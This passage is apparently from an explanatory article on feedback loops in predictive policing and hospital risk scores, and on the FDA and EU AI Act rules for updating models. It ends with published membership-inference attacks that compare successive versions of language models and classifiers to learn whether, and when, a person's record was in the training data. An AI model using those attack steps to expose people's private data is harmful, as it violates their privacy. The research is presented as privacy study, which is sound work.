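To remove the double counting, keep a finding from each district only with probability equal to the other district's current share. The officer records an incident in A with probability 1 − x and an incident in B with probability x. The daily chances of adding a ball become

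red: x · 0.6 · (1 − x)

black: (1 − x) · 0.5 · x

The chances of adding a red ball and of adding a ball of the other colour both contain x(1 − x), which cancels in their ratio. Red's share of the new balls is therefore 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5) = 54.5% whatever the urn holds, so the urn moves towards 54.5% from any starting point. In practice, the officer can draw a second ball after finding an incident and record the incident only if the two colours differ.

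The correction discards about half of the findings in this example. Survey statisticians instead keep every observation and give less weight to those from places they visit more often. Ensign and colleagues point out that the same approach would work here.

Either version of the correction works only if every district has some chance of being patrolled. PredPol's map always showed the 20 highest-ranked boxes, and reweighting cannot supply findings from boxes that officers never enter. When Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on PredPol's algorithm, their simulated department chose between two districts at random, in proportion to the predicted rates. The corrected forecasts fluctuated around the right split, while the uncorrected ones varied wildly between runs. A real department would have to send some patrols to low-ranked boxes. With thousands of boxes, its forecasts would also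 be noisy, because one incident in a rarely visited box would carry a very large weight.

### Calls from the public

PredPol's developers argue that the loop matters little for burglary and car theft, which victims usually report themselves. Residents can call the police even from a district that no officer visits. The urn model supports this argument when reports carry enough weight. If reports and patrol findings count equally, and reports match the true rates, the urn with rates of 0.6 and 0.5 settles at 56.8%, close to the correct 54.5%. If reports make up only a tenth of the weight, it settles at 71%. The argument is therefore much stronger for burglary than for drug possession, which seldom has a victim to report it.

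But residents do not report every crime, and some are more likely to report than others. US victims reported 40% of violent crimes and less than a third of property crimes to the police in 2020, according to federal figures cited by The Markup. White victims were less likely than Black or Latino victims to report violent crime. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research in which people who saw the police as fair were more willing to report crime.

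If two districts have the same amount of crime, but residents report 40% of it in one and 20% in the other, a forecast based only on reports sends two-thirds of patrols to the first. The urn correction cannot fix this, because it adjusts for where officers went, not for differences in how often residents report crime.

### A frozen map and an updated one

Freezing the forecast stops the loop but keeps any bias in the original records. In their Oakland test, Ensign and colleagues set the urn's starting balls from past drug incidents in the city's busiest district (609), its second busiest (379) and a randomly chosen one (7), and used estimated drug use as the true rate. The table compares the share of patrols sent to the busiest district. The frozen column is that district's share of the starting balls.

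| Compared with | Correct share | Frozen | Updated on patrol findings | Updated with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-busiest district | 56.7% | 61.6% | 100% | About 57% |
| Random district | 61.0% | 98.9% | 100% | About 61% |

The frozen forecast is only five points off in the first comparison but almost as wrong as the runaway one in the second. It would also become outdated. In one Los Angeles division, Mohler and colleagues found that 97% of the algorithm's boxes reappeared the next day but only 62% after 30 days.

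Training on a longer period of crime data is a compromise between freezing a model and letting it react quickly. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore using real crime records. They compared PredPol's algorithm with simple density maps built from either the last month or at least a year of crimes, in eight settings that varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents' reports counted.

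PredPol was the most accurate on average in seven of the eight settings, and in most of them it had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods. However, its patrols became more unevenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight settings, while the one-month map's did so in six and the long-memory map's in three. By the last day, the long-memory map was the most accurate in six settings. This fits the urn model, in which forgetting older data speeds up the runaway feedback.

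PredPol's patrols tended to shift towards Black neighbourhoods when the data covered aggravated assaults, but towards white ones in most settings when it covered all crimes. Semsar and colleagues treated the police database as a complete list of crimes and gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, so they could not measure bias already present in the records.

### Arrests and predictions in real cities

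The best field evidence comes from a trial in Los Angeles between November 2011 and January 2013, in which three police divisions took part for 124, 152 and 234 test days. On each test day, a division received a map with boxes marking where to patrol, drawn by either an algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) found no significant difference between the two kinds of day in the proportions of Black, Latino and white people arrested. Arrests inside the algorithm's boxes were about double those inside the analysts' boxes, but arrests per recorded crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded the predictive policing company PredPol.

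These results are reassuring about replacing an analyst with an algorithm for burglary and car crime, but they are weak evidence about feedback. The two maps alternated within the same divisions, so any extra crimes that officers recorded on the algorithm's days also entered the analysts' data. Dividing arrests by recorded crimes has a similar problem, because patrols that find more offences raise both numbers. The analysts' maps may have been biased too, and Brantingham and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the arrests were biased. They also warn that pessimism may be justified if forecasts use arrests or crimes that depend on officers' discretion.

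The trial also gave a reason to expect a weaker feedback loop, since patrols can prevent crimes they would otherwise record. Mohler and colleagues reported that patrols using the algorithm's maps reduced crime by an average of 7.4%. Hospital risk scores have the same problem when care prevents the outcomes they predict.

The Markup analysed predictions for 38 agencies and found more in neighbourhoods with more Black and Latino residents. In Elgin, Illinois, the software issued about 2,900 predictions over 29 months for one low-income housing complex, and 154 for a mostly white area four miles away. Elgin's deputy police chief said the algorithm had used arrests and emergency calls from the complex. But he attributed the heavy police presence there to separate programmes, and most agencies gave reporters no record of whether officers had followed the predictions. The data therefore can't be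 used to determine how much of the inequality in forecasts the feedback loop caused.

According to The Markup, PredPol's founders calculated in 2018 that the algorithm would have targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods in Indianapolis up to 400% more than white ones. A modified version spread predictions more evenly but was less accurate. The company did not adopt it, and its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said the change would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. His argument depends on crime reports showing where the victims are.

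The Markup's *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023) checked 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100 matched a later report of the predicted type of crime, according to beSpacific's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*. The Los Angeles trial also had a low hit rate, because even a good forecast for such a small box is usually wrong on any given day. In that trial, 81 target crimes fell in roughly 8,700 of the algorithm's boxes, or about one per hundred, which was still about twice the analysts' rate.

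### From places to people

Most of the 13 agencies that answered The Markup's questions in 2021 said they no longer used PredPol. In 2023, SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detector, hired PredPol's engineers and planned to move PredPol's customers to its own patrol-management software (Techdirt, *ShotSpotter Looking To Compound Bad Cop Tech Ideas By Acquiring Predictive Policing*, 2023). In June 2026, SoundThinking announced an AI product that searches and connects police data. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, published in July 2026, calls place-based forecasting a natural extension of sending officers to known hot spots, a well-supported tactic, but describes the results of forecasting as mixed.

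Some newer systems select people instead of places. A September 2026 Techdirt post relays a 404 Media investigation into US Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial activity and pass leads to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. These units depend on personal data, which PredPol's algorithm did not need. Officers can find contraband only in the cars they stop, so if the results of those searches shape later leads, the double counting in the urn model would apply to groups of drivers instead of districts.

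## Hospital risk scores and the rules for changing them

A hospital risk score uses data from the electronic health record, such as age, pulse and blood tests, to estimate how likely a patient is to die, develop kidney failure or suffer some other harm. Staff use it to decide whom to watch closely or treat early. Hospitals record almost every death, but when staff act on a warning and the patient recovers, the record shows alarming test results followed by no harm. A model retrained on enough of these records will rate patients with similar results as safe.

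### How a useful alert spoils its training data

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs, and early treatment can often stop it. Suppose 1,000 of a hospital's patients each year have a fast pulse and a high level of lactate, a chemical that builds up in the blood when organs are short of oxygen. Without early treatment, 400 of them would deteriorate. A model trained on the hospital's past records gives these patients a 40% risk of deteriorating. An alert goes off when the predicted risk is 10% or higher, so staff treat all 1,000 promptly, and only 40 deteriorate.

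The new records show a 4% risk for the same warning signs. A model retrained on that year alone would estimate a risk below the 10% threshold and give no alert. Staff would then treat these patients later, 400 would deteriorate, and the next retraining would bring the alert back.

Retraining on all past years only postpones the problem. If the hospital has one year of records from before the alert and n years from after it, the recorded risk is

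(400 + 40n) / (1,000 + 1,000n)

This falls below 10% when n reaches six. The retrained model then gives no alerts for a year, and 360 more people deteriorate than in the year before.

In general, if r is the risk without early treatment and q is the share of harm that the alert prevents, the recorded risk is r(1 − q). The better the alert works, the more the records understate the risk without early treatment. A frozen model keeps its original estimate of 40%, but its success makes it look inaccurate, since patients now do not deteriorate after 96% of its alerts. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* advises teams to rule out data faults first and then always retrain after a significant and sustained loss of performance, a condition that a successful sepsis alert would meet.

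Ordinary care can make high-risk patients look low-risk, even without an alert. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) describes a well-known model that rated pneumonia patients as low risk if they also had asthma. These patients died less often because hospitals treated them more intensively. The model's estimate was fine for predicting deaths under existing care, but dangerous for deciding who needed that care.

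### Two simulations with intensive-care records

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) estimated how much using models degrades them. They simulated that use on the records of 130,000 real patients from New York's Mount Sinai hospitals and MIMIC-IV, a public intensive-care database. They varied the share of correct warnings that prevented the predicted harm from 0 to 75%. They set each model's threshold to catch 90% of the patients who would be harmed, so a worse model mainly produced more false alarms.

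In the first simulation, a model predicted deaths in intensive care and the hospital retrained it at regular intervals. With q at only 5%, one retraining cut specificity, the share of survivors the model correctly leaves unflagged, from 0.44 to 0.27. Among 900 survivors, false alarms would rise from 504 to 657. The model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Most of the decline came in the first two or three retrainings. In the version that the *Annals of Internal Medicine* published, the model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after one retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

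This effect is surprisingly large for such a low q, and a second assumption may explain much of it. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe received less attention and died. Suppose that 1,000 of every 10,000 patients would die. The model flags 900 of them, and staff save 5% of those, or 45 people. It also correctly rates as safe 44% of the 9,000 who would survive, and 1% of that group, about 40 people, die of neglect. These 40 looked healthy, so the model can hardly identify them. To flag 90% of all deaths, it now has to flag about 94% of the others, which requires a lower threshold and causes many more false alarms.

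The results at higher values of q fit this explanation. Averaged over all retrainings, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when q was 5% and to 0.41 when it was 50%, so preventing ten times as many deaths lowered specificity by less than twice as much. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining harms the model even without neglect, but their headline figures include neglect. Those figures are therefore better evidence that the loop exists than of how much harm treatment alone would do to the model.

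The second simulation showed that using one model can make another perform worse. A score for kidney injury helped staff prevent some injuries, and therefore some deaths. The hospital then trained a new mortality model on the resulting records. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. Prevention removed 18 of those deaths from the records with q at 5%, and 185 with q at 50%. The new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58 in the first case and 0.54 in the second. Freezing the kidney score would not prevent this, because its use alone changes the records.

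In the third simulation, two frozen models gave predictions for the same patients. Acting on one prediction changed the patient's condition, which invalidated the other prediction. When staff acted on 10% of correct warnings, 118 kidney predictions and 141 mortality predictions became invalid. At 75%, the numbers rose to 5,841 and 6,962, and the share of valid, correct mortality predictions fell from 0.49 to 0.35. Vaid and colleagues recommend running every relevant model again after each change in treatment, instead of issuing predictions in batches every few hours. They acknowledge that collecting fresh data for each run is expensive.

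In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020), Adam, Chang and colleagues had earlier studied the opposite loop, in which a wrong prediction causes the outcome it predicted. In their example, a model predicts that a patient who could survive will die. If doctors believe the prediction and offer only palliative care, which relieves symptoms without trying to cure the disease, the patient may die and the record will appear to confirm the prediction.

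Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patients would survive with treatment, and the hospital accepts a false-positive rate of 20%, so the model wrongly predicts death for 180 of them. In the worst case, doctors always believe the model and all 180 die. The hospital then retrains on these records and resets the threshold so that the model flags 20% of the remaining 720 recorded survivors, or 144 people. If the model learns the new records exactly, it will now wrongly predict death for 324 of the next 900 such patients, or 36%. After k retrainings, each on the latest records alone, the false-positive rate is

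1 − 0.8^(k+1)

which reaches 74% after five.

Adam and colleagues simulated the feedback loop on 31,269 intensive-care stays over more than 20 years and found that it still did damage, though more slowly. Without the loop, a model updated every year clearly outperformed one trained on the first two years and then frozen, but with the loop it did worse than the frozen model.

The loop also changed which update method worked best. Earlier research on the same hospital's data had favoured retraining on only the past year, because this adapted fastest when the hospital changed its record system. With the loop, that method was one of the worst, and a single small update on the newest batch was the worst. Retraining on all the data, including the original set, limited the rise in false positives. Keeping that data conflicts with privacy, since hospitals may choose small updates to avoid storing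 old patient records.

AUC hardly moved while the false-positive rate kept rising, because the model still ranked patients in about the same order and only the threshold shifted. A hospital that monitors AUC alone would miss the problem. The false-positive rate rose much more slowly when the simulated doctors sometimes followed their own judgement, and Adam and colleagues describe the setting in which doctors trust the model completely as a worst case.

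### Cleaning the records

Both groups tried leaving affected patients out of the retraining data. In Adam and colleagues' test, dropping every patient the model had predicted would die worked almost as well as knowing exactly which records were wrong. But this removes most of the new deaths, the most important cases for training a mortality model. Vaid and colleagues excluded patients whose care had changed, which helped only partly. They also added an input that marked those patients, but the retrained models relied on it too heavily and did worse on later patients.

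The correction for police patrols required every district to have some chance of a patrol. The medical equivalent would be to withhold some alerts at random, but Adam and colleagues expect clinicians to reject random decisions because similar patients would get different predictions. A hospital can at least record which alerts changed a patient's care, and Vaid and colleagues, quoted in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, want health systems to start doing so promptly. Without that record, a hospital that wants data unaffected by the model's alerts may have to discard the records of every patient the model flagged.

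### What frozen scores lose to drift

A hospital that never retrains its model avoids the loop but still faces drift. Vaid and colleagues cite a sepsis model that its users shut down after the COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients. The editorial *Surfacing best practices for AI software development and integration in healthcare* describes two scores in live use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, one for readmission and one for suicidal behaviour. Researchers there divided the number of events observed by the number each score predicted, and found that the two scores drifted differently.

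Two 2026 studies measured drift in models that predict which emergency patients a hospital will admit. Managers use these predictions to prepare beds. The bed error is the daily gap between predicted and actual admissions. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compared a frozen model with versions retrained at different intervals on data from 2019 to 2024.

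| Model | AUC in 2019 | AUC in 2024 | Bed error in 2019 | Bed error in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.852 | 0.799 | 2.73 | 10.6 |
| Retrained weekly | 0.851 | 0.838 | 2.47 | 1.78 |

The frozen model's ranking of patients worsened moderately, but its bed error almost quadrupled. Retraining more often than monthly reduced the error little. Over the whole period, the average bed error was 2.57 with weekly retraining, 2.61 with fortnightly and 2.73 with monthly. These differences were not statistically significant.

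*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model on emergency data from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on the next six years. The frozen model's average AUC was 0.875, higher than the 0.860 it scored in training, but its bed error rose from 0.04 to an average of 7.42, mostly because performance declined between 2020 and 2022. Retraining every six months raised AUC to 0.893. Retraining every three months gave 0.892, so the extra updates did not improve AUC.

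Both studies replayed past records, so the models' predictions could not have influenced the doctors. This matters less for bed planning than for sepsis, because preparing a bed does little to change whether a child needs it. For a score that guides treatment, retraining would bring both gains and the damage that Vaid and colleagues simulated, and these results can't show which would be larger.

### Recalibration

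When a model still ranks patients well but its percentages are wrong, a hospital can correct the percentages without retraining. It passes each predicted risk p through a simple formula:

log-odds(p′) = a + b · log-odds(p)

For a risk p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are their logarithm. Staff choose a and b so that the corrected risks match recent outcomes. If a model gives a group of patients a 20% chance of admission but the hospital admits 30% of them, the odds should be 0.43 instead of 0.25. With b = 1, recalibration multiplies every patient's odds by about 1.7, which moves a patient at 50% to 63%.

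Recalibration estimates only two numbers, so it needs far fewer records than retraining, takes almost no compute and retains little information about any individual patient. The original parameters stay frozen, so the model cannot forget what it has learned.

As long as b is positive, recalibration keeps patients in the same order, so it cannot recover any lost AUC. In the paediatric study, AUC fell by 0.053 for the frozen model and by 0.013 with weekly retraining. Recalibration alone would have left the full 0.053 fall. It can correct the bed error, however, because that error depends on the sum of the predicted risks. The frozen model increasingly underestimated admissions among the patients it rated as high risk, and a value of b above 1 would raise high risks while lowering low ones. A hospital that mainly wants bed numbers could reasonably recalibrate each month and retrain much less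 often.

The treatment loop also affects recalibration. In the sepsis example, patients with a predicted risk of 40% deteriorate only 4% of the time, so recalibration would scale their predicted risk down to match.

*Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring* notes that a change in medical coding may need only a small fix to the software that feeds the model, without recalibration or retraining. For other changes, recalibration is not enough. In 2016, international guidelines redefined sepsis in terms of organ failure instead of signs of inflammation. The review *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* reports that models trained on the old definition perform erratically against the new one. A hospital would have to relabel its past cases and retrain its model.

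*Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, a 2026 article, argues that academics have no systematic science of retraining and reward building new models more than maintaining existing ones. It uses eye medicine as its example.

### Changing a medical device in the United States

The FDA distinguishes between locked and adaptive software, and it authorises a device on the evidence for a particular version. If a maker significantly changes a locked device, it normally has to apply again. An adaptive device, which keeps learning, could in principle need a new application after every significant update.

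The FDA lets device makers get planned changes authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with its application, and if the FDA authorises it, the maker can make the changes it describes without applying again. The agency issued final guidance in December 2024 and a further version in August 2025. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. Makers can include a plan in an application under any of the three main routes to market, including those for devices similar to existing products and for the highest-risk devices.

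For a sepsis alert, a maker might write a plan like this:

1. Every three months, re-estimate a and b for each hospital from its last 12 months of records, and change nothing else.
2. Test the new version on records that played no part in the update. Release it only if it catches at least 85% of sepsis cases overall and in each age, sex and ethnic group, and keep the old version ready in case of problems.
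3. Assess what could go wrong, such as records that earlier alerts have altered, and explain how the tests would detect it.

The maker would also have to tell hospitals that the risk figures can change. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the guidance covers labelling and quality-control duties and includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new application. For example, the plan above would not cover extending the same alert to predict heart failure.

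The weak point of such a plan is the testing. If the test records come from a hospital that already uses the alert, successfully treated patients will count as false alarms, and a retrained model that has stopped flagging them may score better than the old one. Limiting how often the model changes does not solve this. The maker needs test data from hospitals without the alert, or a record of which alerts led to treatment.

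Outsiders also have trouble judging how well the plans work. The FDA's summary of its guidance doesn't include the number of devices that have used a plan. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits of past and current FDA submissions, which found that makers omitted technical details needed to evaluate a model's reliability and changes.

### The EU AI Act on systems that keep learning

The EU AI Act applies its strictest product rules to "high-risk" systems, including many AI medical devices that need an outside check before sale. Two of the Act's provisions cover systems that keep learning after release.

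The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that "possibly biased outputs" will influence the system's later inputs. They must also take measures against any feedback loops that remain. This wording fits the loop that Adam and colleagues studied, in which a wrong prediction produces false evidence for itself. It is less clear that it covers a sepsis alert whose correct warnings prevent the harm, because the alert's output is not biased and the distortion appears only after retraining. A cautious developer would treat both as feedback loops.

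Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification". Changes that the maker set out in advance and that the first assessment covered do not count. *Recital 128* describes a system that keeps learning after release as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Like the FDA's plan, the exemption requires the maker to define the limits before the learning starts.

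RAPS's *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements* reports that European guidance for medical devices repeats the exemption. Device makers must also follow the EU's medical device law, which has its own test for significant changes. Bird & Bird's *Navigating the interplay of MDR and AIA* warns that the two tests may be hard to align, so an update that is exempt under one law may still need approval under the other.

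These rules were due to start applying to some high-risk systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as certain systems in education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 15 or of the exemption for planned changes. The section containing Article 43 was not postponed, but the exemption has little practical effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply.

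Systems on the market before these dates come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. This gives the maker of an older risk score a reason to leave it frozen, or to make only small changes, even if it is losing accuracy.

The amendment also lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, especially in systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. The organisation processing the data must not pass it on and must delete it after correcting the bias. A hospital could use this permission to check whether retraining has made an alert miss more cases in one ethnic group, which an overall accuracy figure would not show.

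The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed exempting AI medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk requirements while keeping the power to add specific rules later, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to the Council of the EU.

### Freedom to update against bounded change

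Makers can point to the admission studies, in which the frozen models' bed errors grew severely within a few years. If each correction needed a new application, hospitals would keep using versions that their makers already knew how to improve. The law firm Ropes & Gray makes a similar point in *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024), calling the plans particularly useful for devices that are meant to evolve. The makers' trade body MedTech Europe objects to having to comply with the AI Act and medical device law in parallel. It supported folding the AI requirements into device law, but the July amendment kept both sets of rules.

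Regulators want to limit learning after release because it can introduce a fault after the last inspection. *Diachronic and synchronic variation* lists harmful associations in new data, sudden forgetting and deliberate data poisoning as risks. Poisoning a learning model can affect every later patient, whereas an attack on a locked model's inputs affects only individual outputs. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argues on similar grounds against moving devices out of the Act's main rules. It says the devices would keep the high-risk label but lose the obligations that give it meaning, and that copying parts of the Act into device law would not close the gap.

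The evidence on timing favours periodic, bounded updates over continuous learning for most hospital scores. Monthly retraining did about as well as weekly in one admission study, and six-monthly did as well as quarterly in the other. A maker can therefore spend weeks or months testing each version with almost no loss of accuracy. Continuous learning would leave no time for such testing. If the score affects treatment, it would also train on the most recent records, which the score has altered most.

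The makers' case is stronger for changes that nobody could have planned. A maker with a change control plan in 2015 might have scheduled regular recalibration, but it could not have included a definition of sepsis that did not yet exist. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* notes that evidence can lag too, because a randomised trial usually takes at least a year, by which time the model it tested may be out of date. For changes that can't be planned, faster review of new applications would help patients more than a longer list of changes approved in advance.

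## Attacks that compare successive versions of a model

If a hospital retrains its risk score every six months, anyone who can query an old version and a new one can compare their answers. Much of the difference comes from the records the hospital added or removed in between. Membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data, is therefore easier against a series of versions than against a single model. A long series can also reveal when the hospital added the record and when it removed it.

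### Subtracting one version from the next

The simplest model is an average. Suppose a clinic publishes the average age of its 999 patients, 50, and then the average for all 1,000 after one more person joins, 50.03. Neither figure reveals anyone's age, but together they reveal the newcomer's:

1,000 × 50.03 − 999 × 50 = 80

*How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (Jagielski, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that the same subtraction works on longer records. An attacker who has someone's record and a single published average can tell whether the record contributed to it only if each record contains many more measurements than there are people in the data. After an update, the attacker can subtract the old average, and the number of measurements per record then has to exceed only the number of people added.

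Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026), in *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*, derived the best possible attack on averages. Suppose each update adds n records, and let m be the distance between the target record and the population average, in standard deviations across all the measurements. For an attacker who sees the versions just before and just after the record went in, the strength of the signal relative to the noise is about

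m/√n

For an attacker who sees only the last version after T updates of n records each, the signal is m/√(nT), because every later record dilutes it. A typical record with 400 independent measurements has m = 20. With 100 records per update and 100 updates, the signal is 2 for an attacker who compares successive versions and 0.2 for one who sees only the last. The corresponding AUCs are about 0.92 and 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing.

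An attacker who knows which update to examine gains nothing from the rest of the series. Michel and colleagues extended the attack to neural networks, since each training step also changes the parameters by an average over a batch of examples.

### Recovering sentences from an update

*Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2020) presented the first systematic attack on updated language models, which recovered whole phrases. The models were of the kind that suggest the next word on a phone. The attacker can query the versions before and after an update and sees the probability of every possible next word. A phrase's differential score is the total increase in the probabilities of its words from the old version to the new one, so a five-word phrase can score at most 5. A search program builds the highest-scoring phrases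 one word at a time, so the attacker does not need to know what the new data contains.

To test the search, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues planted invented phrases, such as "NASA used deadly carbon devices", in the new data. A phrase made of rare words scored 2.83 when five copies were planted among 20 million words of Reddit comments. Phrases that mixed common and rare words scored only 0.23 with five copies but 3.04 with 50. The two-version search recovered one phrase in full, whereas an earlier attack on a single model had failed to fill in one missing word of a five-word phrase that appeared twice as often.

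They then retrained the Reddit model with messages from a newsgroup about the Middle East. Given only the word "Turkey", a search comparing the two versions ranked "Turkey searched an American plane" second, although the phrase appeared six times in the messages and never in the Reddit comments. A search using only the new version did not place it in the top 10,000. After an update with a hockey newsgroup, the top results included "National Hockey League champions", which would reveal the subject of the private conversations to an attacker.

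Adding harmless data to the update didn't hide the planted phrases. Retraining from scratch with up to twice as much public data left a score of 3.04 almost unchanged. Continuing to train the old model on the new data alone takes less compute, but it raised the score to between 3.25 and 3.56. Another round of training on public data before release cut the score from 3.27 to 0.26. This agrees with the result for averages, since the attacker no longer sees the model as it was right after training on the private data.

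### Evidence from several updates

Jagielski and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell if a known record was in an update. Their attack measures the model's error on the record before and after the update, then takes the difference or the ratio. When a model that classifies pictures of clothes was updated with ten images, the best attack using only the new version was 52% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Using both versions raised accuracy to 79%. With 320 images in the update, accuracy using both versions was 70%.

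The gain from having the old version varied between datasets. On shopping records, an attack that compared versions reached only 58%, against 51% without the old version. But an attacker can also flag only the clearest cases. On the clothing images, about 90% of the records flagged as new in this way were correctly identified.

When a model has been updated several times, an attacker can try to work out which update included a record. Random guessing at both whether a photograph was new and which of eight updates included it succeeds 6.25% of the time. Jagielski and colleagues got both right 38.1% of the time by comparing each version with the one before. To learn only whether a record was in any of the updates, comparing the first version with the last worked best on the shopping records, while comparing neighbouring versions worked best on the photographs.

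Drift in the data can increase the exposure. Jagielski and colleagues trained a model to tell animals from vehicles using cats and aeroplanes, then updated it with birds and cars. The attack was 69% accurate, compared with 56% when the update replaced cars with trucks and cats with dogs, which the old model already classified fairly well. A large change forces the model to fit the new examples closely. But with only a mild shift, the easier pair was more exposed, so exposure does not depend only on the size of the change.

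### When a record entered and left

These attacks assume that data is only ever added, or that the attacker compares two versions at a time. A company that keeps collecting data and also honours deletion requests does both, and the same record can enter and leave more than once. Fu, Hong, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Timing is Everything*, built an attack for this situation:

1. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar data and updates it many times, adding and removing records at each step.
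2. For thousands of those records, the attacker notes the substitute's confidence, the probability it gives to the record's correct label, after every update. The attacker knows when each record entered and left.
3. A small neural network that reads sequences in both directions, called a bidirectional LSTM, trains on these series. It learns to mark each update as an entry, an exit or no change.
4. The attacker queries every version of the real model with the target record and runs the resulting series through the network. A final step pairs each exit with an earlier entry.

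The method depends on a difference between adding and removing data. When a record is added, the model's confidence on it rises quickly and stays fairly steady. After the record is removed, confidence fluctuates as later updates change the model. A pairwise attack, which compares neighbouring versions, can wrongly detect these fluctuations as the record being added again. In one example, a record was removed at update 36 and added back at update 70, but the pairwise attack placed its return at update 40.

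Fu and colleagues tested three small language models, with 70 to 220 million parameters, that classified film reviews, newsgroup posts and pairs of sentences. Each went through 80 updates, and each update added and removed 0.5% or 1% of the training data. The researchers also fine-tuned two larger Llama models through 40 updates. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision (of the versions the attacker named as using the record, the share that did) and recall (of the versions that used the record, the share the attacker named).

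| Models attacked | Updates | New attack | Each version judged alone | Neighbouring versions compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language models | 80 | 84–91% | 65–82% | 39–61% |
| Llama, 3 and 8 billion parameters | 40 | 84–95% | 66–74% | 38–52% |
| Image classifiers | 60 | 71–80% | 57–75% | 43–67% |

An attack can reach an F1 score of 74% while barely distinguishing the versions that used a record from those that didn't. In one Llama test, the attack that judged each version alone flagged nearly every version as having used the record. Its recall was therefore almost 100%, and its precision was 59%, the share of all versions that had used the record, which gives an F1 of 74%. The new attack scored 95% on the same test, a real improvement.

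The attacker doesn't need to know much about the target. Building the substitute from a different dataset lowered the attack's F1 by at most 5 points, and using a different network design lowered it by at most about 2. But a poor guess about the size of the updates lowered it by up to 18.

Two features of the tests favour the attacker. Almost all the records that Fu and colleagues tested had entered or left the training data at some point, and none had stayed out throughout. The scores therefore don't measure how often the attack would wrongly flag a record the company never used. The models were also heavily overfitted. The film-review model was 99% accurate on its training data and 43% accurate on new reviews, so its confidence on a record changed sharply when the record entered the training data. A model that performs about equally well on training data and new data would give a weaker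 signal.

### What the dates reveal

Fu and colleagues give the example of an online service that updates its model with recent queries. A user who falls ill asks many questions about the illness, and these are used in the next few updates. After getting better, the user stops asking and may later request deletion of the sensitive queries. An attacker who works out when the queries entered and left the training data could reconstruct a timeline of the illness.

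The entry date is more informative than the exit date. It shows that the user had asked the questions by then, and if the service uses queries promptly, it is close to the start of the illness. The exit date shows when the user requested deletion or when the company's retention period ended, either of which could be long after the recovery. The attacker must already have the text of the queries, which would usually reveal the illness anyway. The dates add the most information when the attacker has an undated record, such as a leaked message or a medical file, and the date itself is sensitive. Jagielski and colleagues similarly note that the update in which a patient joined a medical dataset could show when the patient contracted the disease.

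### Old versions and detailed answers

An attacker who starts after a model has been updated needs to query its old versions, and many remain available. Fu and colleagues cite two machine-learning platforms that keep multiple versions available, and OpenAI, which offers dated snapshots of its models. If a company retires its old versions, an attacker can save outputs while each one is live, but has to choose the target record in advance. Models that run on users' phones are harder to withdraw, since some people are slow to update and others may copy the files.

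The attack weakens quickly when the attacker has only some of the versions. Against one small language model, its F1 score was 90% with all 80 versions, 73% with a random half of them and 48% with a quarter. Always guessing that a record is in the training data would also score 73% if the average record was in that data for 57% of the versions, which is close to the share in the Llama test above. The claim that periodic access still poses a substantial threat is therefore doubtful for this attack. A company could reduce its exposure by updating its internal model often but releasing only an occasional version.

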